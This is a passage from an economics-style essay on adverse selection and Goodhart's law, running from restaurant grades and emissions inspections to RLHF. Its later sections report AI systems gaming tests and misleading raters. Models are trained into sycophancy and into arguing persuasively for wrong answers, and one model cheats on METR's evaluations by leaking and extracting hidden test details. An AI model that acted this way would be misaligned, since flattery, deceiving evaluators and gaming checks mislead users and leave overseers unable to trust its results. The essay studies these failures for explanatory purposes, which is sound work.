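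In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found a different explanation for the fall. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then declined as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. Jin and Leslie missed the peak because their hospital data began in 1995, and they compared Los Angeles with all of the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak.

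Orange County, just south of Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants. Its rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards when Los Angeles did. The estimated effect was about the same as in Los Angeles, even though none of those counties had changed its policy. Ho and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the model, which used other digestive disorders as a second comparison. It assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for these disorders followed the same trend as admissions for foodborne illness. In fact, admissions for the other disorders were rising while those for foodborne illness were falling.

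The table converts their estimates for 1995 to 1999 into percentage changes in foodborne admissions.

| Area treated as having new grade cards | Compared with | Model | Compulsory display | Optional display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | rest of California | original | −27% | −24% |
| Rest of Southern California | rest of the state, including Los Angeles | original | −24% | −27% |
| Los Angeles | rest of California | corrected | −18% | −14% |
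| Los Angeles | rest of Southern California | corrected | 0% | +6% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because both areas went through the outbreak, but its estimate is imprecise. With data from 1993 to 2009, the 95 percent confidence interval for compulsory display runs from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of about 23 percent. A benefit as large as the original estimate therefore looks unlikely, but the cards could still have prevented some illness.

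In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have improved hygiene in the neighboring counties too.

In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied that any effect of grading should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors there had more than 20,000 restaurants to visit and typically inspected each only once or twice a year. Yet the estimated effect appeared in the first quarter of 1998 across the whole region, including San Diego, 120 miles away. Admissions had also been falling since 1994. The outbreak is a much better explanation than grading.

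Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the hygiene scores or revenues, but the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, more lenient inspections could explain at least part of the rise in scores.

Grades can be unreliable even when inspectors do not want to be lenient. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. He concluded that New York's inspectors differed so much that they undermined the reliability of the city's grades.

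### Surgeons who can choose their patients

A surgeon can improve her published score without operating any better if she chooses healthier patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They found that these report cards led doctors and hospitals to avoid severely ill patients. The cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they raised spending and worsened health, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

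Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients who need an operation. Eighty of them have a 1 percent chance of dying if she operates. The other 20 are frail and have a 10 percent chance of dying with the operation and a 20 percent chance without it. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths, and her published death rate will be about 2.8 percent. If she turns the frail patients away, her published rate falls to about 1 percent, but expected deaths among the 100 rise to 4.8.

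Report cards can allow for this by comparing the number of a surgeon's patients who die with the number expected from their medical records. But she may still know more than the records show. Suppose that, based on the records, all 20 frail patients have a 10 percent risk of death, but she can tell that the risk is 5 percent for ten of them and 15 percent for the other ten. If she accepts only the lower-risk ten, her frail patients will die at about half the predicted rate, and she will look exceptionally skilled.

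### Inspectors who depend on their customers

Inspectors and rating agencies are *certifiers*, outsiders who test quality and vouch for the result. Buyers can rely on a certifier if its test tracks quality, it is independent of those it tests, and it has something to lose from giving a false grade. The report cards failed because a low death rate could reflect healthier patients instead of better surgery. Even a certifier with a good test can mislead people if it needs the goodwill of those it tests.

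In the early 1990s, drivers in most of California needed an emissions certificate every two years, and private garages carried out the inspections. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, reported that these garages failed too few cars, even though they also sold repairs and could profit from failing more. He had earlier compared private inspections with roadside checks by state officials, who had nothing to gain from either result. The officials failed about 40 percent of cars, while private inspectors failed about 20 percent of similar cars. If the officials were right, a quarter of the certificates went to cars that should have failed.

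Inspectors could help a car pass by warming it up before measuring the exhaust, or by checking under the hood less strictly. They did not do this for newer cars at dealerships, where a warranty covered the repairs, so a failure cost the driver less.

Hubbard then asked why garages would give up repair work. He matched inspections from 1990 and 1992 in Fresno, California. Among drivers who used one of 29 neighboring garages in both years, 72 percent of those who had passed in 1990 went back to the same garage, compared with 56 percent of those who had failed. His full model, which allowed for prices and other differences between garages, also implied that drivers were about 30 percent more likely to return after a pass. He estimated that a garage failing one more car each month would eventually lose about $47 a month in profit from inspections.

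Hubbard tested another explanation for the switching, that a failed test taught drivers their car needed a different kind of garage, but the data did not support it.

Reputation worked well in this market, but it rewarded garages for leniency. Ratings can encourage an online seller to be honest because the buyers who leave them want a good product. Drivers want a certificate, and the people who breathe the exhaust do not choose the garage. Regulators kept each garage's failure rate out of the press because publishing it would have helped drivers find the most lenient inspectors.

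The state tried to deter garages from passing cars that should fail. Undercover officials brought in cars prepared to fail, and if one passed, they cited the garage and the inspector. Such checks deter false passes only if they are frequent or the penalties are severe. If officials detected one false pass in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed about $47,000 to outweigh the $47 profit from each, leaving aside any income from repairs. Few garages could pay such a fine, though the threat of losing a license might deter them as effectively.

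Standard & Poor's, which certifies the credit quality of bonds, charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the bonds' issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but the difference disappeared after the switch. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, but it is hard to explain why the ratings rose where expected fees were higher unless the fees had influenced them.

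Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with auditors' pay in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

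The auditors in this group were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The experiment both made them more independent and gave them more to lose, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

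## Scores, mimics and trading programs: selection without a strategic insider

Adverse selection can arise without anyone deceiving, planning or even knowing about quality. The auditors in Gujarat had access to the true emissions and a reason to report something else, but a market without insiders who exploit what they know can still suffer from adverse selection, and so can other processes that pick winners.

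### What adverse selection requires

Akerlof's model requires only that car owners compare the price with what their car is worth to them. They need not mislead anybody. An owner who keeps a good car because he values it above the price lowers the average quality on sale, whether or not he has thought about how buyers will react. Akerlof also used the model to discuss dishonesty, treating the sale of a bad car at the common price as misrepresentation and the lost gains from trade as its cost.

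Adverse selection can occur even when owners don't know the quality of their cars. Suppose careful people look after their cars and also tend to keep their possessions for a long time. The cars on sale will then be worse than average, even if no owner considered quality when deciding to sell. Ignorance shared by buyers and sellers does not have this effect by itself, since all the cars come to market in Akerlof's symmetric case.

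Adverse selection arises when the decision to take part depends on quality in a way the other side cannot or does not price. Greenwald and Stiglitz do not rely on deception in their analysis. The reason quality and participation are linked also affects what happens next. If careful owners keep their cars at any price, the price falls to the average value of the cars still for sale and the market continues. The market unravels only if a lower price drives more of the good cars away.

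### Annuities and postcodes

The other side may even have the relevant fact on file. Finkelstein and Poterba (2014), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using "Unused Observables" in Insurance Markets*, studied 52,824 annuities that a large British insurer sold between 1988 and 1998. Annuity customers who live longer cost the insurer more, but it set its prices by age and sex alone, even though it also recorded every customer's postcode.

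Finkelstein and Poterba matched the postcodes to census data on local areas of about 9,000 people. A 65-year-old man from an area with average education had a 10.7 percent chance of dying within five years, compared with 9.7 percent in an area one standard deviation better educated. People from better-educated areas also bought larger annuities. The text of the study gives the difference as 0.13 to 0.22 percent, but those figures appear to be changes in the logarithm of the payment, which would make the difference about 14 to 25 percent.

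The insurer was therefore selling its largest annuities disproportionately to people who would collect them for longest, at the same rates it offered everyone else. Finkelstein and Poterba call this "asymmetrically used" information. Harvard had treated its employees' ages in the same way.

Some customers may have bought more because they expected to live long. Finkelstein and Poterba call this "active" selection and contrast it with "passive" selection, in which people buy more for reasons unrelated to their own life expectancy. Passive selection is plausible here, because the law made retirees convert much of their pension savings into an annuity, and people in prosperous areas had probably saved more. The insurer's costs would be the same either way.

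The obvious remedy for selection on a recorded trait is to price the trait. One insurer began pricing annuities by postcode in 2007, and most had followed within a few years. By 2010 a 65-year-old man in London received 4.28 percent less per year than one in Glasgow for the same money. Finkelstein and Poterba suspect, but do not prove, that insurers had held back for fear of bad publicity and new regulation. Even after allowing for the local area, people who chose certain kinds of annuity still lived longer than others.

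### Choosing by a noisy score

In economics, *selection on observables* depends only on recorded traits or scores, not on anyone's private knowledge. Choosing by an inaccurate score is a simple example, and it can give disappointing results for a different reason than adverse selection does.

Suppose a plant breeder wants beets with heavy roots and scores thousands of seedlings to predict which will grow them. Each score is the seedling's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. Because their distributions are identical, each accounts for half of a given score on average, so a seedling that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2.

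In general, if *a* is the variance of quality and *b* the variance of the error, a seedling with score *s* has an expected quality of *s* × *a*/(*a* + *b*). When the error's spread is three times that of quality, its variance is nine times as large, and a score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 0.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a version that allows quality and error to be correlated.

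A breeder who expected a quality of 4 will be disappointed, but the top-scoring seedling is still her best choice because expected quality rises with the score. She can correct for the error by halving every score, since the seedlings remain available when she values them less, whereas owners of good cars withdraw them when buyers offer less. If she were buying from growers who knew the true quality, a grower with a seedling of quality 3 and a score of 4 would refuse an offer of 2, and she would face adverse selection as well as noise.

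### When high scores become worthless or harmful

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Now suppose the breeder measures quality perfectly, except that one seedling in a thousand has a recording mistake that adds or subtracts a random amount of up to 10. The table compares the expected quality at each score, with the standard deviation of quality set at 1.

| Score | Normal error, same spread as quality | Normal error, three times the spread | Rare large mistakes |
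|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Correlation of score and quality | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

The score with rare mistakes has by far the highest correlation with quality, but it is useless for picking out the very best seedlings. Only one seedling in about 3.5 million has a true quality above 5, while one in 4,000 gets a score above 5 by mistake.

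Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selection can fail completely when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If such an error is independent of quality, and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, then raising the required score far enough leaves the chosen items no better on average than items picked at random. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the chosen items keeps rising with the required score. The recording mistakes in the example cannot exceed 10, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but they have the same effect over this range of scores.

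A high correlation between score and quality is therefore weak reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough guide for errors with very heavy tails. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49 percent by score can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the threshold is 14 percent.

Heavy tails can make selection useless, but as long as the error is independent of quality, the chosen items are no worse than a random draw. A trade-off between quality and appearance can make them worse. Suppose each seedling has ten units of growth to divide between root and leaves. A unit of root adds 1 to both quality and the score, while a unit of leaf adds nothing to quality but 2 to the score, because the breeder can see leaves more easily. An all-root seedling has a quality of 10 and a score of 10, while an all-leaf seedling has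 a quality of 0 and a score of 20. A breeder who picks the highest scores therefore gets the seedlings with the worst roots and would do better choosing at random.

If seedlings also differ in total growth, the vigorous ones can have more of both root and leaf, so a high score may again be a good sign. The result depends on whether seedlings differ more in vigor or in how they divide their growth. The same arithmetic applies to people who split a fixed number of hours between doing a job and making it look good, whether they do this to win or out of habit.

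### Goodhart's law and its varieties

These are all examples of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect guide, as height is when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. That example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes this kind as the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can discount the score, as the breeder does by halving her scores.

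In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes, much as it does in the breeder's records above a score of 4. The causal kind occurs when changing the measure does not change the goal. If heavy roots usually come with dark leaves because both need rich soil, dyeing the leaves dark will not make the roots heavier. Only the adversarial kind requires a person who deliberately games the measure.

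Other authors classify the law by outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "weak" when further selection is useless and "strong" when further selection is harmful, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how heavier-tailed error moves a process from weak to strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a "benign" form, which covers the breeder's normally distributed errors. In this case, the correlation between score and quality shrinks toward zero among the very highest scorers, but their expected quality continues to rise.

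### Harmless butterflies in poisonous colors

Natural selection can produce what looks like fraud without any intention to deceive. Many harmless animals resemble poisonous or foul-tasting species, and predators that have learned to avoid those species avoid the mimics too. Biologists call this *Batesian mimicry*. The mimics do not know about the resemblance, which spread because the ancestors that looked most like the harmful species were the most likely to survive.

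Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 4 from eating a poisonous one that looks the same. If a share *m* of these butterflies is harmless, an attack is worth *m* − 4(1 − *m*) on average, which is positive only when *m* is above 80 percent. The bird does best to leave them all alone unless the harmless mimics exceed that share, in which case it attacks and the poisonous butterflies lose their protection too.

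Mimicry should therefore protect less as mimics become more common. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* explains how this can keep mimics and non-mimics in balance within one species, because looking like a poisonous butterfly stops being an advantage once mimics are too common. In some butterfly species, only some females are mimics. *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes* attributes the mixture in one such species, on several Japanese islands, to this kind of balance.

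Mimics also tend to be rare in the field. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports 1,405 butterflies from defended species and 61 of their mimics. That fits the theory, but the mimics could be scarce for other reasons.

Experiments have found that predators attack a poisonous species more when it has more mimics. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* disputes the usual explanation because those experiments kept the total number of prey constant, so every added mimic replaced a poisonous animal. In the study's simulation, protection depended on the number of poisonous animals, not their ratio to mimics, and the mimics often did no harm. The objection to the experiments is sound, but a simulation cannot show that real predators behave the same way.

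If the usual theory is right, mimicry is more stable than Akerlof's market, where a low price drives owners of good cars out and their departure lowers the price further. Poisonous butterflies cannot leave when birds grow bolder, and the mimics lose their advantage as they become more common.

### Costly signals in animals

Animals can also signal honestly without meaning to. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a burden such as a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden. In 1990 Alan Grafen used a mathematical model to show that such signals can be honest if they burden worse animals more, which is essentially Spence's condition for schooling. Natural selection takes the place of the worker's calculation, since animals that signal more than their quality can support leave fewer offspring.

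Later critics denied that honest signals have to be wasteful. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2001 that an honest animal may lose nothing by signaling, provided that a cheat would. Suppose strong birds have a dark patch and fight any rival that has one but retreats when challenged. A strong bird stands its ground and loses nothing by having the patch, while a weak bird with one gets hurt. In 2020 Dustin Penn and Számadó went further and argued that Grafen's model had never supported Zahavi's idea, because it relies on differences in what each animal loses and gains by signaling, not on waste as such. The critics seem right about the logic. A warranty works the same way, since it costs little to a seller whose refrigerators rarely break down.

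### Programs that learn to set prices

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) studied a market in which neither buyers nor sellers planned. Two simple programs offered to sell an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Each client valued the asset at its true worth plus a random amount reflecting her own circumstances. She bought from the cheaper program if its price was no higher than her valuation.

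The asset is worth 2 on average, but a seller who charged 2 would lose money, because clients are more likely to buy when it is worth 4 than when it is worth 0. The break-even price is 2.68. At that price, a client buys about 60 percent of the time if the asset is worth 4 and 30 percent of the time if it is worth 0. About two thirds of sales are then of the valuable asset, so the assets sold are worth about 2.68 on average.

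The programs started with no information about the asset or the clients. Each kept a running estimate of its profit at each of 139 prices, usually charged the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tried another at random. After each client, it used the resulting profit or loss to adjust the estimate for the price it had charged. Colliard and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times, with a million clients each time.

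The final price averaged 4.97, more than enough to cover the cost of adverse selection. The programs also charged more than in a comparison market where the client's decision was unrelated to the asset's value. Adverse selection therefore affected their prices, although neither the programs nor the clients modelled it.

The programs also overcharged, but they were not colluding, because they could not base their prices on each other's past prices. When both charged 5, each earned 0.30 per client on average, and either could have earned 0.59 by cutting its price to 4.90. But profits from single clients varied so much, with a standard deviation of 1.71, that a program needed many trials to detect the gain, and it experimented less and less over time. Adverse selection made profits less erratic, so the markup over cost was smaller with it than without it.

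The programs learned from the profit or loss on each sale. They could not have done so if the asset's value had stayed hidden after the sale, as it does with a credence good.

### What a strategist adds

A strategic insider may make adverse selection much worse by adapting to each defense, even if adverse selection does not require one. Akerlof mentions that Indian housewives had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar, and that someone had deliberately added stones of the same color and shape as the rice. Stones that get in by accident vary in color, so a cook would find most of them.

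Suppose a buyer checks one of the ten parts in each machine she buys, and each machine has one faulty part. If the faults fall at random, she finds 10 percent of them. If the seller knows which part she always checks, he can put the fault in another part, and she finds none. She can get back to 10 percent by choosing the part at random each time. A defense that works against accidents may need to be redesigned to work against an opponent.

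A defense against selection can also give people a reason to evade it. While British insurers ignored postcodes, nobody had a reason to lie about where they lived. Finkelstein and Poterba point out that once the postcode affects the price, a buyer could set up a sham address.

The results on noisy scores offer little reassurance about systems that manipulate their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they left adversaries out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when AI systems are optimized for an imperfect score, says that its findings may not hold once a system can actively manipulate the score.

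Strategy can defeat defenses that work against chance, as the opposing view holds, but adaptation does not require a strategist. According to *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, too many mimics dilute a warning signal until evolution favors predators that discriminate better. Those predators then catch the poorer mimics and spare the closer ones, so the resemblance can improve without any plan. The remaining difference is foresight, since mimics improve only after predators have eaten the less convincing ones, while a person can find a way around an inspection before it has caught anybody. None of these studies compares the same market with and without a strategic insider, so we cannot tell from them how much damage foresight adds.

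The informed side's foresight can also help the uninformed side. Sellers of good refrigerators offer warranties, and clean restaurants post their grades, because they can predict what customers will infer if they don't. Seedlings can't do this, so a breeder looking for the one with the best root has to find a better way to measure roots.

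## Language models trained on human approval

Developers of language models face a harder version of the breeder's problem, because they use a score to change what the model produces as well as to pick the best results. They usually do this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. If raters cannot tell whether an output is correct, this training may improve how outputs look without improving their quality.

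### How approval becomes a score

Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate examples of good answers. People then compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if one answer scores *d* more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), or about 73 percent when *d* is 1.

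Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*βr*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developers push for high scores.

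Suppose that when a user states a mistaken belief, the original model corrects it 70 percent of the time and agrees the other 30 percent. If raters prefer agreement in 73 percent of comparisons, training with *β* = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 54 percent, and *β* = 2 raises it to 76 percent. If raters prefer the correction by the same margin, the share falls to 14 percent with *β* = 1 and 5 percent with *β* = 2. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a mistaken user *sycophancy*.

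### Compared with used cars

The rater resembles Akerlof's buyer, since she sees how an answer reads but may not be able to tell whether it is correct. RLHF has no equivalent of Akerlof's seller, who knows the car's quality and acts on that knowledge. A model may contain information about whether its answer is right, but the training works the same way even if it doesn't.

The score corresponds to the price in Akerlof's market, with two differences. Akerlof's cars all sell at one price, while each answer gets its own score, which reflects whatever raters notice. Lowering the price drives good cars off the market, but subtracting 10 from every score would have no effect, because every answer's probability would shrink by the same factor and the rescaling would cancel the change. The spiral of falling prices and falling quality therefore has no equivalent here.

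Training on human approval shifts the whole supply of answers toward those that raters prefer, so correct answers become more or less common depending on whether raters like them more than wrong ones. In Akerlof's market, owners keep good cars that are worth more to them than the market price, so the cars on sale are never better on average than the whole stock. A model has no better use for its correct answers, so they are not withdrawn in this way, and training on approval can improve quality wherever raters can recognize it.

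RLHF is more like the case of the breeder who picked seedlings by their leaves and got poor roots. It doesn't involve adverse selection in the sense that applies to cars and insurance, because no decision to take part depends on hidden quality.

### Three minutes to judge a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong outputs harder to detect. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset.

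Both tasks had *gold labels*, verdicts the researchers could treat as correct. For QuALITY, three to five people with no time limit had settled each answer. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The evaluators had much less time. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, though the passage would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

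For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was a general model trained on users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded any output that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
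|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The last column shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, though they report these figures as percent. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60 percent more of the wrong outputs, and in the first row they ended up doing worse than chance.

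Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, some passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program.

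Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels. Those models gave correct outputs more often, and their false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the harm, since the training method was the same.

### What the reward model could not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, but they dispute that this experiment shows what ordinary RLHF does. They examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY were not given the story, so they could reward an argument about it only for how plausible it sounded.

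The language model was given little more text, because the code cut each story from about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it answered no for 86 to 88 percent of them. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

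They then gave both models enough of the text and repeated the training with the general reward. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. But they had also switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. To separate these effects, they kept the other changes and cut the stories again. The model then learned to do little better than guess, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not the whole difference from the original result.

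Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check long sources. An appendix to their paper shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission. Their human evaluators had the story, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had much less information than the people it stood in for. The QuALITY result is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when a developer gives the models adequate information.

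The objection is weaker for the programs. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or either of the human studies, so the models' outputs remain the only explanation for the evaluators' mistakes.

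In most cases, the model given shortened stories could not have worked out the right answer, yet it became better at arguing for a wrong one. This is accidental evidence that a model can learn to argue for wrong answers without detecting its own errors. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance here. The model may have had no internal record of its errors, or the method may have missed it.

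### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 because of the behavior this kind of training had produced. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

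The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish figures showing how much each change contributed.

Before the release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' reactions. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

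OpenAI had in effect used approval twice, first to train the model and then to check the result. The check could not reveal a fault in the training, because an answer that flatters a user earns a good rating both times. A driver makes a similar mistake when he recommends the garage that sold him a gearbox he didn't need. In an earlier statement, quoted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, though some users might have discovered the problem over weeks of use.

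This case is better evidence than the QuALITY experiment that the problem occurs in practice. However, the ratings came from users judging answers to their own questions, and paid raters judging answers to other people's questions may be less easily flattered.

### Where newer models get the habit

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistaken suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, when the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers generated. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

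Whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on how strongly raters feel as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over each of nine mediocre corrections 60 percent of the time, but choose a tenth, excellent correction over the agreeing answer 99 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, each mediocre correction scores about 0.4 lower than the agreeing answer, and the excellent one scores about 4.6 higher. The corrections therefore score slightly higher on average than the agreeing answer, so training reduces agreement even though raters favored it in nine of the ten pairings.

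RLHF is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text moved toward a wrong answer when the prompt attributed it to somebody, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source.

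A second habit, giving up a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, appeared later in training. The text-prediction models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training gave them up more often. Some of these versions had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet on anyone's preferences, so preference training cannot be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and larger commercial models may differ.

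Preference training can still make other kinds of misleading language more common. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On tasks about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Tests, proofs and a model that cheats

Developers can avoid human judgment where a computer can check the output. Tests can check a program, and proof-checking software can confirm every step of a formal proof. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on all the APPS tests improved at programming, so thorough tests clearly help with short programs that have precise specifications. They help less with a request such as "make this code easy to maintain", because no test captures all of what the user wants. Similarly, a proof checker cannot verify that the theorem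 is the one the user had in mind.

A model may also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June 2026 while trying to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

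METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

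The estimates differ so much partly because few tasks are long enough to tell such models apart. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When METR excluded runs that involved cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It thought the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

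An automatic grader is thus limited in the same way as a rater with three minutes. It checks whether the output passes, not whether the model solved the problem as intended. METR, which could read the model's written reasoning, detected some of the cheating, but any it missed would have counted as success under all three rules. The trade magazine R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and of "fabricating research results" in its system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing.

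### AI critics

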